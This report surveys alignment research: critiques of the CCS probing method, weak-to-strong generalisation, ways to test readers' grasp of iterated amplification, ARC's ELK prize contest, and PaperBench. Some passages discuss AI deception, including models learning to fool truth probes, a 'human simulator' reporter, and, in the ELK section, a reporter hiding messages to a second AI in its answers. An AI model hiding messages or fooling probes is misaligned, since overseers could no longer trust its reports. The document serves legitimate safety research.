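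| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have opposite answers but the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups but can't determine which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the one that scored higher on the test questions. This is a small use of the correct answers, but it means no probe can score below 50 per cent, because one that is right 40 per cent of the time is scored as 60 per cent.

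On average over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8.

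### The plan in Burns's separate post

In a separate post for alignment researchers, Collin Burns explained why he wanted such a method. People can't label the answers to questions that only a superhuman AI could answer, so he wanted one that needed no human labels. We might then learn something about much more capable models from a success on today's models.

He also listed what the paper didn't show. It didn't show that current models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that future models will represent truth in a simple way, or that CCS can distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say. The last is the central difficulty of ELK, and Burns thought that CCS alone would probably not overcome it. In his plan CCS was only one component:

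- Change the method to find every feature in the model that behaves like truth, by repeatedly searching for a new one unrelated to those already found.
- Hope that there are few of them, perhaps two to eight, though he thought 1,024 would probably be manageable too.
- Pick out the model's own beliefs with further tests that need no labels. On questions too hard for any human, for example, "what a person would say" should come out near 50 per cent, while the model's belief should be confident.

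The published method stops after finding one such feature. A reviewer on the forum later noted that Burns's post discusses the risk of finding the wrong feature, but the paper doesn't.

Christiano probably wrote the most informative comment on the post, since Burns's reply refers to the commenter's "current thinking on ELK". The commenter thought that how simply a model represents the truth mattered more than labels. If reporting the truth is much simpler for a model than predicting which answer will score best, ordinary training with labels should also teach it to report the truth. The commenter gave this better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level, and Burns gave a similar hypothesis about 75 to 80 per cent.

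The commenter said that CCS covered about half the gap between asking a model directly and training a probe on correct answers, but the paper's averages suggest about 40 per cent without the bias correction and a quarter with it. Another commenter objected that an ELK solution has to keep working when people train an AI against it, since the AI might learn to fool the probe. Burns agreed that his proposal didn't yet meet this requirement, but he thought the easier problem was worth solving first.

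### What other people found in the method

A forum moderator knew of dozens of people who wanted to start working in this area. They could begin with the code, but Fabien Roger warned in a footnote to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) that the original download and repository "contain major bugs". He recommended his own corrected version or one from EleutherAI, an open research group.

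Roger first measured something the paper had not, the accuracy of probes with random weights and no training. On some easy sets of questions they averaged 75 per cent, partly because of the rule that keeps scores above 50. CCS still did better, but 50 per cent was the wrong baseline. He also checked the loss on new questions. A probe that ignores its input and gives every statement the same probability p has a loss of

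p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1,

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. The loss of the trained probes was sometimes higher than this. They often called both "Yes" and "No" true, or both false, and still got the answer right because they were usually more confident in the right direction.

Roger also ran CCS 20 times, each time excluding the directions in the activations that it had already found, and accuracy fell only slightly. Combinations of these probes often work too, so he estimated that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 yes-or-no facts. Twenty such facts distinguish about a million possibilities, compared with 1,024 in Burns's plan.

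A CCS co-author replied that the 20 probes might all be giving the same answers, which is possible. If every true statement had the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one had (−1, −1, …, −1), each number alone would be a perfect probe, but there would be only one feature to find. Roger counted directions, but the plan depends on how many of them disagree about what is true.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and their colleagues at Google tested whether CCS finds knowledge at all. They proved that its loss doesn't favour knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe,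 or that the activations contain the information it needs, so they also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes learned to identify the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, almost half the probes still predicted her opinion on the questions that attitude affected.

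A commenter found the banana result confusing, because a probe that only detects "Banana" would give both statements in a pair the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". So the activations must have contained that combination in a form a simple probe could read, which is surprising.

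The loss may not have been responsible for the original results. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that an older method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the original paper's experiments. The results seem to have come mostly from pairing the statements. This is hard to see from the code, where the formula looks like the main idea, and one reviewer admitted that the loss function "had some mystique".

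In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that they had been keen to apply CCS but now put the chance that it would be directly helpful for alignment below 5 per cent. They put the chance that related methods would also be unhelpful at about 70 per cent. Their main worry was that such a method might find what some simulated character knows instead of what the model knows. Burns had raised much the same problem in his post, so the criticism weakens the case for CCS as a finished method more than it weakens his plan. It is still a problem for the plan, because an unsupervised test that picks out whatever is most prominent may find a very long list of candidates.

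### The problem after CCS

Later work, including EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project, kept parts of Burns's approach. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears, which gives researchers a known gap between what a model can work out and what it outputs. The best probe in those tests used paired statements, as CCS does, but was trained on labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features before the search, though this doesn't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

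In 2025 a group including researchers at Anthropic had some success with a different unsupervised method, which trains a model on mutually consistent labels that it generates itself. They found that the method works only for concepts already prominent in the model, a limit similar to the one Farquhar and colleagues had found. As of late 2026, the original CCS looks like an influential first attempt, and nobody has solved ELK in the worst-case form that Christiano posed.

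The release of CCS let outsiders discover within months that the results meant less than many people thought. But one forum reader believed that misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer than those about other popular work, because the ideas behind it were good and people wrongly thought the experiments had confirmed them.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns's next project, at OpenAI, took another approach to the same question. In "weak-to-strong generalisation", a small model stands in for people and a large one for a superhuman AI. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then compare the result with a second large model trained on correct labels. If the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, the large one 72 per cent, and the comparison model 80 per cent,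 the large model has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60 per cent of it.

OpenAI published *Weak-to-strong generalization* in December 2023 with code and a $10 million grants programme. In the repository's notes, the researchers state that the code is "not well tested" and doesn't use exactly the paper's settings. They call it a re-implementation, meaning that they wrote the experiment again for release. In their experience, it gives "qualitatively similar results" when the weak and strong models differ greatly in size and the user runs it with several random seeds. They also give expected results for two datasets, so newcomers can check their own results against them.

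This is unusually frank, and anyone who reads it knows not to expect the paper's numbers. The main program also covers only questions with two possible answers. The paper also included chess puzzles and the reward models used to train ChatGPT, and large models recovered much less of the gap on the reward models. Someone who knew only the code would miss the least encouraging result, which came from the task closest to how companies train assistants.

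The code also can't show whether a small model is a good substitute for a person. OpenAI's announcement of the work listed "fixing the disanalogies in our setup" as future work. One disanalogy is that a superhuman AI will have read a vast amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a large model imitates a small model's mistakes. Another is that today's large models have already learned from people who could do the test tasks, but nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman tasks. Either difference could make the experimental results look more hopeful than they should.

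Outsiders have still made good use of the idea. *Getting started with AI Alignment research* gives beginners detailed instructions because its author found that running the released experiments was "not a straightforward task". EleutherAI used publicly available models and found that large models consistently outperformed their weak supervisors on 21 datasets. Most of its attempts to improve on the basic method failed, and only an extra term that rewards the large model for confidence showed signs of helping consistently.

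OpenAI disbanded the team behind the project in May 2024, but others have continued the work. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combined several weak models into a better supervisor and reported significant improvements. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing a weak supervisor by what the student inherits from it. Such work can make the student more accurate, but a higher score in this set-up is evidence about superhuman AI only to the extent that people will supervise such AI the way a small model supervises a large one.

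## Testing whether readers can work without the originator

Someone can run an agenda's code, or praise its explainer, without understanding the agenda. A writer who wants to know whether readers understand it has to give them a task and see how well they do it. The easiest task is reading the draft while the writer watches.

### Watching someone read

A commenter on Wentworth's call for explainers suggested doing "user research" on writing. The writer sits beside someone from the intended audience, or joins them on a video call, and asks them to think out loud as they read. The commenter strongly suspected this would be an easy gain.

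Zhu learned only after publishing his FAQ, from a comment, that one of its warnings had led a reader to drop a sensible guess about HCH. If he had sat beside that reader, he would have heard the guess and seen which sentence changed the reader's mind.

The writer has to keep quiet during the reading, because answering a question gives readers help they won't have when working alone. It is better to note the question and see whether a later passage answers it. A handful of readers will find the worst passages. With five readers, a passage that confuses one person in three has an 87 per cent chance of confusing at least one of them, but the chance is only 41 per cent for a passage that confuses one in ten. Each new draft needs new readers, since the old ones have already worked out what the writer meant.

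This test finds only the confusion that readers notice. Someone who takes "short-term preferences" to mean "narrow preferences" will read on without realizing the mistake, and the writer won't find out about it.

### Marking three explainers against Dai's list

The writer needs a list of likely mistakes to catch the ones readers don't notice. Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* is the best such list for iterated amplification. The writer can use it to check how well readers have understood Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* and Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*.

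The table shows how each text would guide somebody who had read only that one, including any comments by Christiano printed in it. "Right" means they would reach Dai's answer, "wrong" means they would fall into the confusion he corrected, and "silent" means they would have too little to go on. The marks are this report's own reading, and neither Dai nor the three writers have checked them.

| Dai's entry | Cotra | Zhu | Nguyen |
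|---|---|---|---|
| "Alignment" means intent alignment | Silent | Right | Right |
| Short-term preferences are not narrow preferences | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "Preferences" means actual preferences, such as those on reflection | Silent | Wrong | Wrong |
| Corrigibility is not the same as serving short-term preferences | Silent | Right | Right |
| "Act-based" means based on short-term preferences-on-reflection | Silent | Silent | Right |
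| "Act-based corrigibility" has meant both a method and its result | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Learning that the user wants corrigibility is not enough | Silent | Silent | Wrong |
| Distillation is mostly reinforcement learning | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Reinforcement learning leaves an outer alignment problem | Silent | Right | Right |
| The AI would not simply be corrigible to its user | Silent | Silent | Wrong |
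| "Strategy stealing" is not copying a strategy | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **Right, wrong, silent** | **0, 1, 10** | **4, 1, 6** | **5, 3, 3** |

None of the three writers can be blamed for much of what they left out. Cotra and Zhu published in 2018, before Dai's list came out around the end of September 2019, and Nguyen included no material released after that month. Two of the entries are about terms that none of them used, "strategy stealing" and Hubinger's "act-based corrigibility".

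The longer texts cover more of the list. Cotra's covers one entry, Zhu's five and Nguyen's eight. Zhu was right on four of five and Nguyen on five of eight. Review probably explains some of that difference, since Zhu corrected the serious errors Christiano had found in his drafts and Nguyen left the text as it was. Nguyen had also chosen to be wrong rather than vague, which lowers the score under this kind of marking.

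Omissions can do more harm than the table suggests. Cotra's summary never uses the word "corrigibility", so readers won't misunderstand it, but much of the case for safety depends on it. Her example also comes close to one of Dai's points without making it. H, who trains the assistant, works for a client, and Cotra wants the AI to stay aligned with H's values. But her introduction says the AI will remain aligned with the user's interests. She doesn't discuss what happens if H and the client want different things.

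Several of the marks are open to argument:

- **Cotra on distillation.** A kinder marker would give her half, because reinforcement learning is among the methods she lists.
- **Zhu on preferences.** He says the AI optimises for something like the rating we would give an action "if we just saw it act", which is close to what Dai says Christiano doesn't mean. But Zhu is writing about approval, which Christiano does want to use in training, and Christiano endorsed the FAQ.
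- **Zhu on corrigibility.** He keeps it apart from approval, which earns the mark. But he defines it as alignment plus extreme caution, while Dai's definition is about letting people modify the AI.
- **Nguyen on distillation.** A footnote offers supervised learning and reinforcement learning as alternatives. Only Christiano's printed comment tells readers which he prefers.
- **Zhu and Nguyen on outer alignment.** Dai thought that existing writing had neglected this problem, yet both describe something like it. Zhu's sceptic asks whether the AI might only learn to look good. Nguyen imagines an AI that earns more approval by working fast and a little sloppily, and over time becomes unsafe. If Dai had a narrower problem in mind, both marks should be "silent".

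The entries aren't independent, either. Nguyen's belief that the user always knows better than the AI led to wrong marks on both preferences and learning corrigibility. Nguyen thought the AI could easily infer that people don't want to lose power, and that this would fail only if the user wanted to lose it "in the moment". Dai argues that the AI acts on what the user would want after reflection, which the AI may misjudge. A strict marker would mark a third entry wrong for the same belief, because Nguyen's definition of "act-based" includes short-term preferences but not reflection.

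The marking key may also contain mistakes, as Dai warned, and it is incomplete. A commenter added a twelfth confusion, the belief that the first round of training produces an AI of roughly human ability. Cotra would lose a mark on this point, while Zhu would gain one because he starts from a limited question-answering system and accepts that it may get many details of our values wrong. Nguyen starts from a "weak and safe AI" and leaves open how it compares with a person.

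### Turning the list into questions

The table marks texts, and a clear text can still leave a reader confused. To test the readers themselves, a writer can turn each entry into a question about a case that no document discusses. For example:

- An AI that is trying to help its owner misreads a label and gives the dog the wrong medicine. Is it aligned in Christiano's sense? (Yes.)
- A user tells a company's assistant to change its own rules so that it obeys nobody but him, and it refuses. Has Christiano's method failed? (Not necessarily, because the AI also has to satisfy its developer and perhaps the authorities.)
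- A rival AI keeps its plan secret. Can an aligned AI still "steal" its strategy? (Yes, by finding one that works as well.)

Yes-or-no questions are quick to mark but easy to guess. Someone who guesses at all 11 has an 11 per cent chance of getting at least eight right, and a 3 per cent chance of at least nine. Asking for a sentence of explanation largely removes the problem. Testing some people who haven't read the explainer also helps, since otherwise the writer may be measuring what the readers already knew.

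For a harder test, the writer could remove Christiano's comments from Nguyen's draft, give the draft to someone who has studied a different explainer, and ask them to underline whatever Christiano would want to correct. By the classification used earlier, he corrected seven errors and four overstatements in the part he read. The writer would also have to count false alarms, because a reader who underlined every line would catch them all. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would test whether readers can answer new questions as Christiano would, which is the middle of the three standards of transfer.

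### The ELK contest

The highest standard for an explanation is that readers can extend the agenda, and the most direct way to test this is to invite them to try. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation, Christiano and Mark Xu were working on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ways of doing this.

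ARC treats research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the part of the AI that answers questions, which ARC calls the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible world in which this training produces a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows. One such counterexample is enough to defeat the proposal, even if the world it describes is unlikely.

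In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for work that fell well short of solving the problem. ARC listed the counterexamples it already had, and a proposal won at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new one to break it. The top prize was $50,000. ARC wrote that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it wasn't trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC could hire.

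The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the top prize on offer.

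ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the proposals into families according to the counterexample that defeated them. The main ones included these:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are sensitive to what is really happening | The reporter uses the AI's internal state like a dice roll, to pick one of the worlds that would fit the video | Honourable mention |
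| Penalise a reporter that would help someone predict what people believe | The reporter simulates a person in a scrambled form that nobody can put to other uses | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI do some task | The reporter hides messages to the second AI in its answers | Prize |
| Penalise answers that jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed | The AI may describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect | Prize |
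| Penalise drawing on too many parts of the AI | Predicting what people will believe may need fewer parts than finding the truth | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger AIs | A stronger AI may begin to predict in an entirely new way, and simulating a person may then be the simplest addition | Prize |

The proposals in which the reporter helps a second AI show how the game worked. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to hide a message in the phrasing of its answers. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that didn't prevent it. Some entrants prevented it by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could instead hide its message in answers about facts that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.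 Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out that example, so ARC had to assume that whenever tampering is possible, there are many relevant facts that people can't check. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the proposals that had forced ARC to make it.

### Misunderstanding or difficulty?

ARC didn't record which proposals failed because the entrant misunderstood the problem and which failed because the problem is hard, but its descriptions are enough to infer a rough division.

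Some entrants seem to have missed the conditions. They proposed adding sensors or making them harder to tamper with, when ARC was asking what to do if nobody can prevent tampering. Others proposed giving people AI assistants, but ARC's human simulator is already meant to imitate a person with a lot of that help. This kind of misunderstanding was plainer in the contest's public comments, where somebody asked whether the AI could tell a real diamond from a picture by turning on a light and watching how it refracted. That might protect a diamond, but ARC was using the diamond only as an example.

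Other people understood the aim but overlooked a requirement. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people share. Somebody replied that this would probably make the AI worse at prediction, so developers who left it out would outcompete those who used it, and ARC wanted a method that stayed competitive. The proposals for sensitive answers are another example, because ARC had already listed the counterexample that defeated them.

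The prize-winning proposals failed because the problem was hard. They dealt with every listed counterexample, and ARC had to imagine a worse world to defeat them. The 32 prizes amount to 16 per cent of the proposals, but the share that cleared the bar may have been higher, because ARC didn't give one person separate prizes for several proposals. The other 84 per cent didn't necessarily fail through misunderstanding. ARC says that it made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that the absence of a prize "isn't a consistent signal" of a proposal's value. Later entrants could also face a higher bar, because they had to deal with any counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments.

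The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by how many entrants had arrived at the same ideas, most of which it had also considered. This is good evidence that entrants learned ARC's way of thinking from the write-up. It is weaker evidence that they could take the work further, although ARC found some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it. The overlap may also be partly due to the strategies worked through in the write-up, since many entrants developed variations on them.

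The contest also wasn't a full test of whether readers could work without the originators. ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, "no matter how 'dumb'", and, time permitting, to tell people who emailed an outline whether it was on track. Not all the winners were newcomers, either. They included Abram Demski, who had argued with Christiano about short-term preferences in 2019, and Vikrant Varma, who later helped show what was wrong with CCS. But one award recipient had been on LessWrong for only about a month. Another entrant spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and didn't produce an exciting solution, but came to understand the write-up well enough to "nitpick it".

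Even people who learnt the game well could miss its purpose. One participant later wrote that seeing the method in action had been the most valuable part, but that the write-up felt like a paper without an introduction or discussion. They had heard people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and where the AI that knew so much was supposed to come from. A contest entry wouldn't have revealed this confusion, because people can propose a solution without knowing why the problem matters. ARC could have found it by asking on the entry form what would remain to be done if the proposal worked.

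### Rebuilding a result from the paper

If an agenda has produced experiments, a writer can ask readers to repeat one from the text alone. Rahtz did this with work on learning from human preferences, and it took him eight months. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues at OpenAI, is a standard test of this kind for AI agents. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICML, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, an agent has to write the code from scratch, run the experiments and get matching results.

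They wrote the grading rubrics with the papers' original authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the work into ever smaller requirements, until each one is something a grader can simply pass or fail. There are 8,316 of these altogether, or about 416 for each paper. The requirements have weights, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose that a paper has two experiments, the first with twice the weight of the second. An agent that meets three of the first experiment's four equally weighted requirements and none of the second's would score

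(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.5,

or 50 per cent. Partial credit like this helps someone testing an explainer, because it shows where readers got stuck.

Starace and colleagues let agents search the web but forbid them to use the authors' own code or anyone else's copy of the work. Otherwise an agent could download the program and score well without understanding the paper. Anyone who tests an explainer by asking readers to reproduce the work needs the same rule, at least if the originator has released code.

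The best agent in the main trial averaged 21 per cent. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs to try a few of the papers. On three of them, the best human attempts averaged 41 per cent after 48 hours, against 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. The AI scores date from early 2025 and are no guide to what current systems can do. The human score is more relevant to explainers, because well-qualified people with a published paper and two days met less than half of the weighted requirements. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the papers rather than the time limit.

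The agents receive a page of clarifications with each paper, so the test isn't quite a reproduction from the text alone. Without the clarifications, an agent could lose marks for failing to guess something the paper left out. But if the aim is to test the text, the tester wants to find those omissions. Someone adapting the method for an explainer could withhold the clarifications at first, then hand them over one at a time and record which ones the reader needed.

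### When there is no finished result

A rubric like this can be written only after the work is finished, when the authors know which experiments mattered and what the results were. Most alignment agendas have few experimental results to reproduce, and those may be the least important part. For example, a reader could repeat Christiano's five toy experiments perfectly and still think that distillation is only imitation.

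Rahtz felt that his eight months had made him a better engineer but not a much better researcher. Running experiments and judging which ones would answer the question are separate abilities, and a reproduction mainly tests the engineering because the paper has already chosen the experiments.

For an unfinished agenda, the more informative test is to give readers an open problem and have someone who understands the agenda judge their attempts, as ARC did. The judge is usually the originator. The ELK entrants could find out within weeks whether their proposals held up, because the people who had set the problem were available to look for counterexamples. Readers who take over an agenda after its originator has left will have to find the counterexamples themselves.
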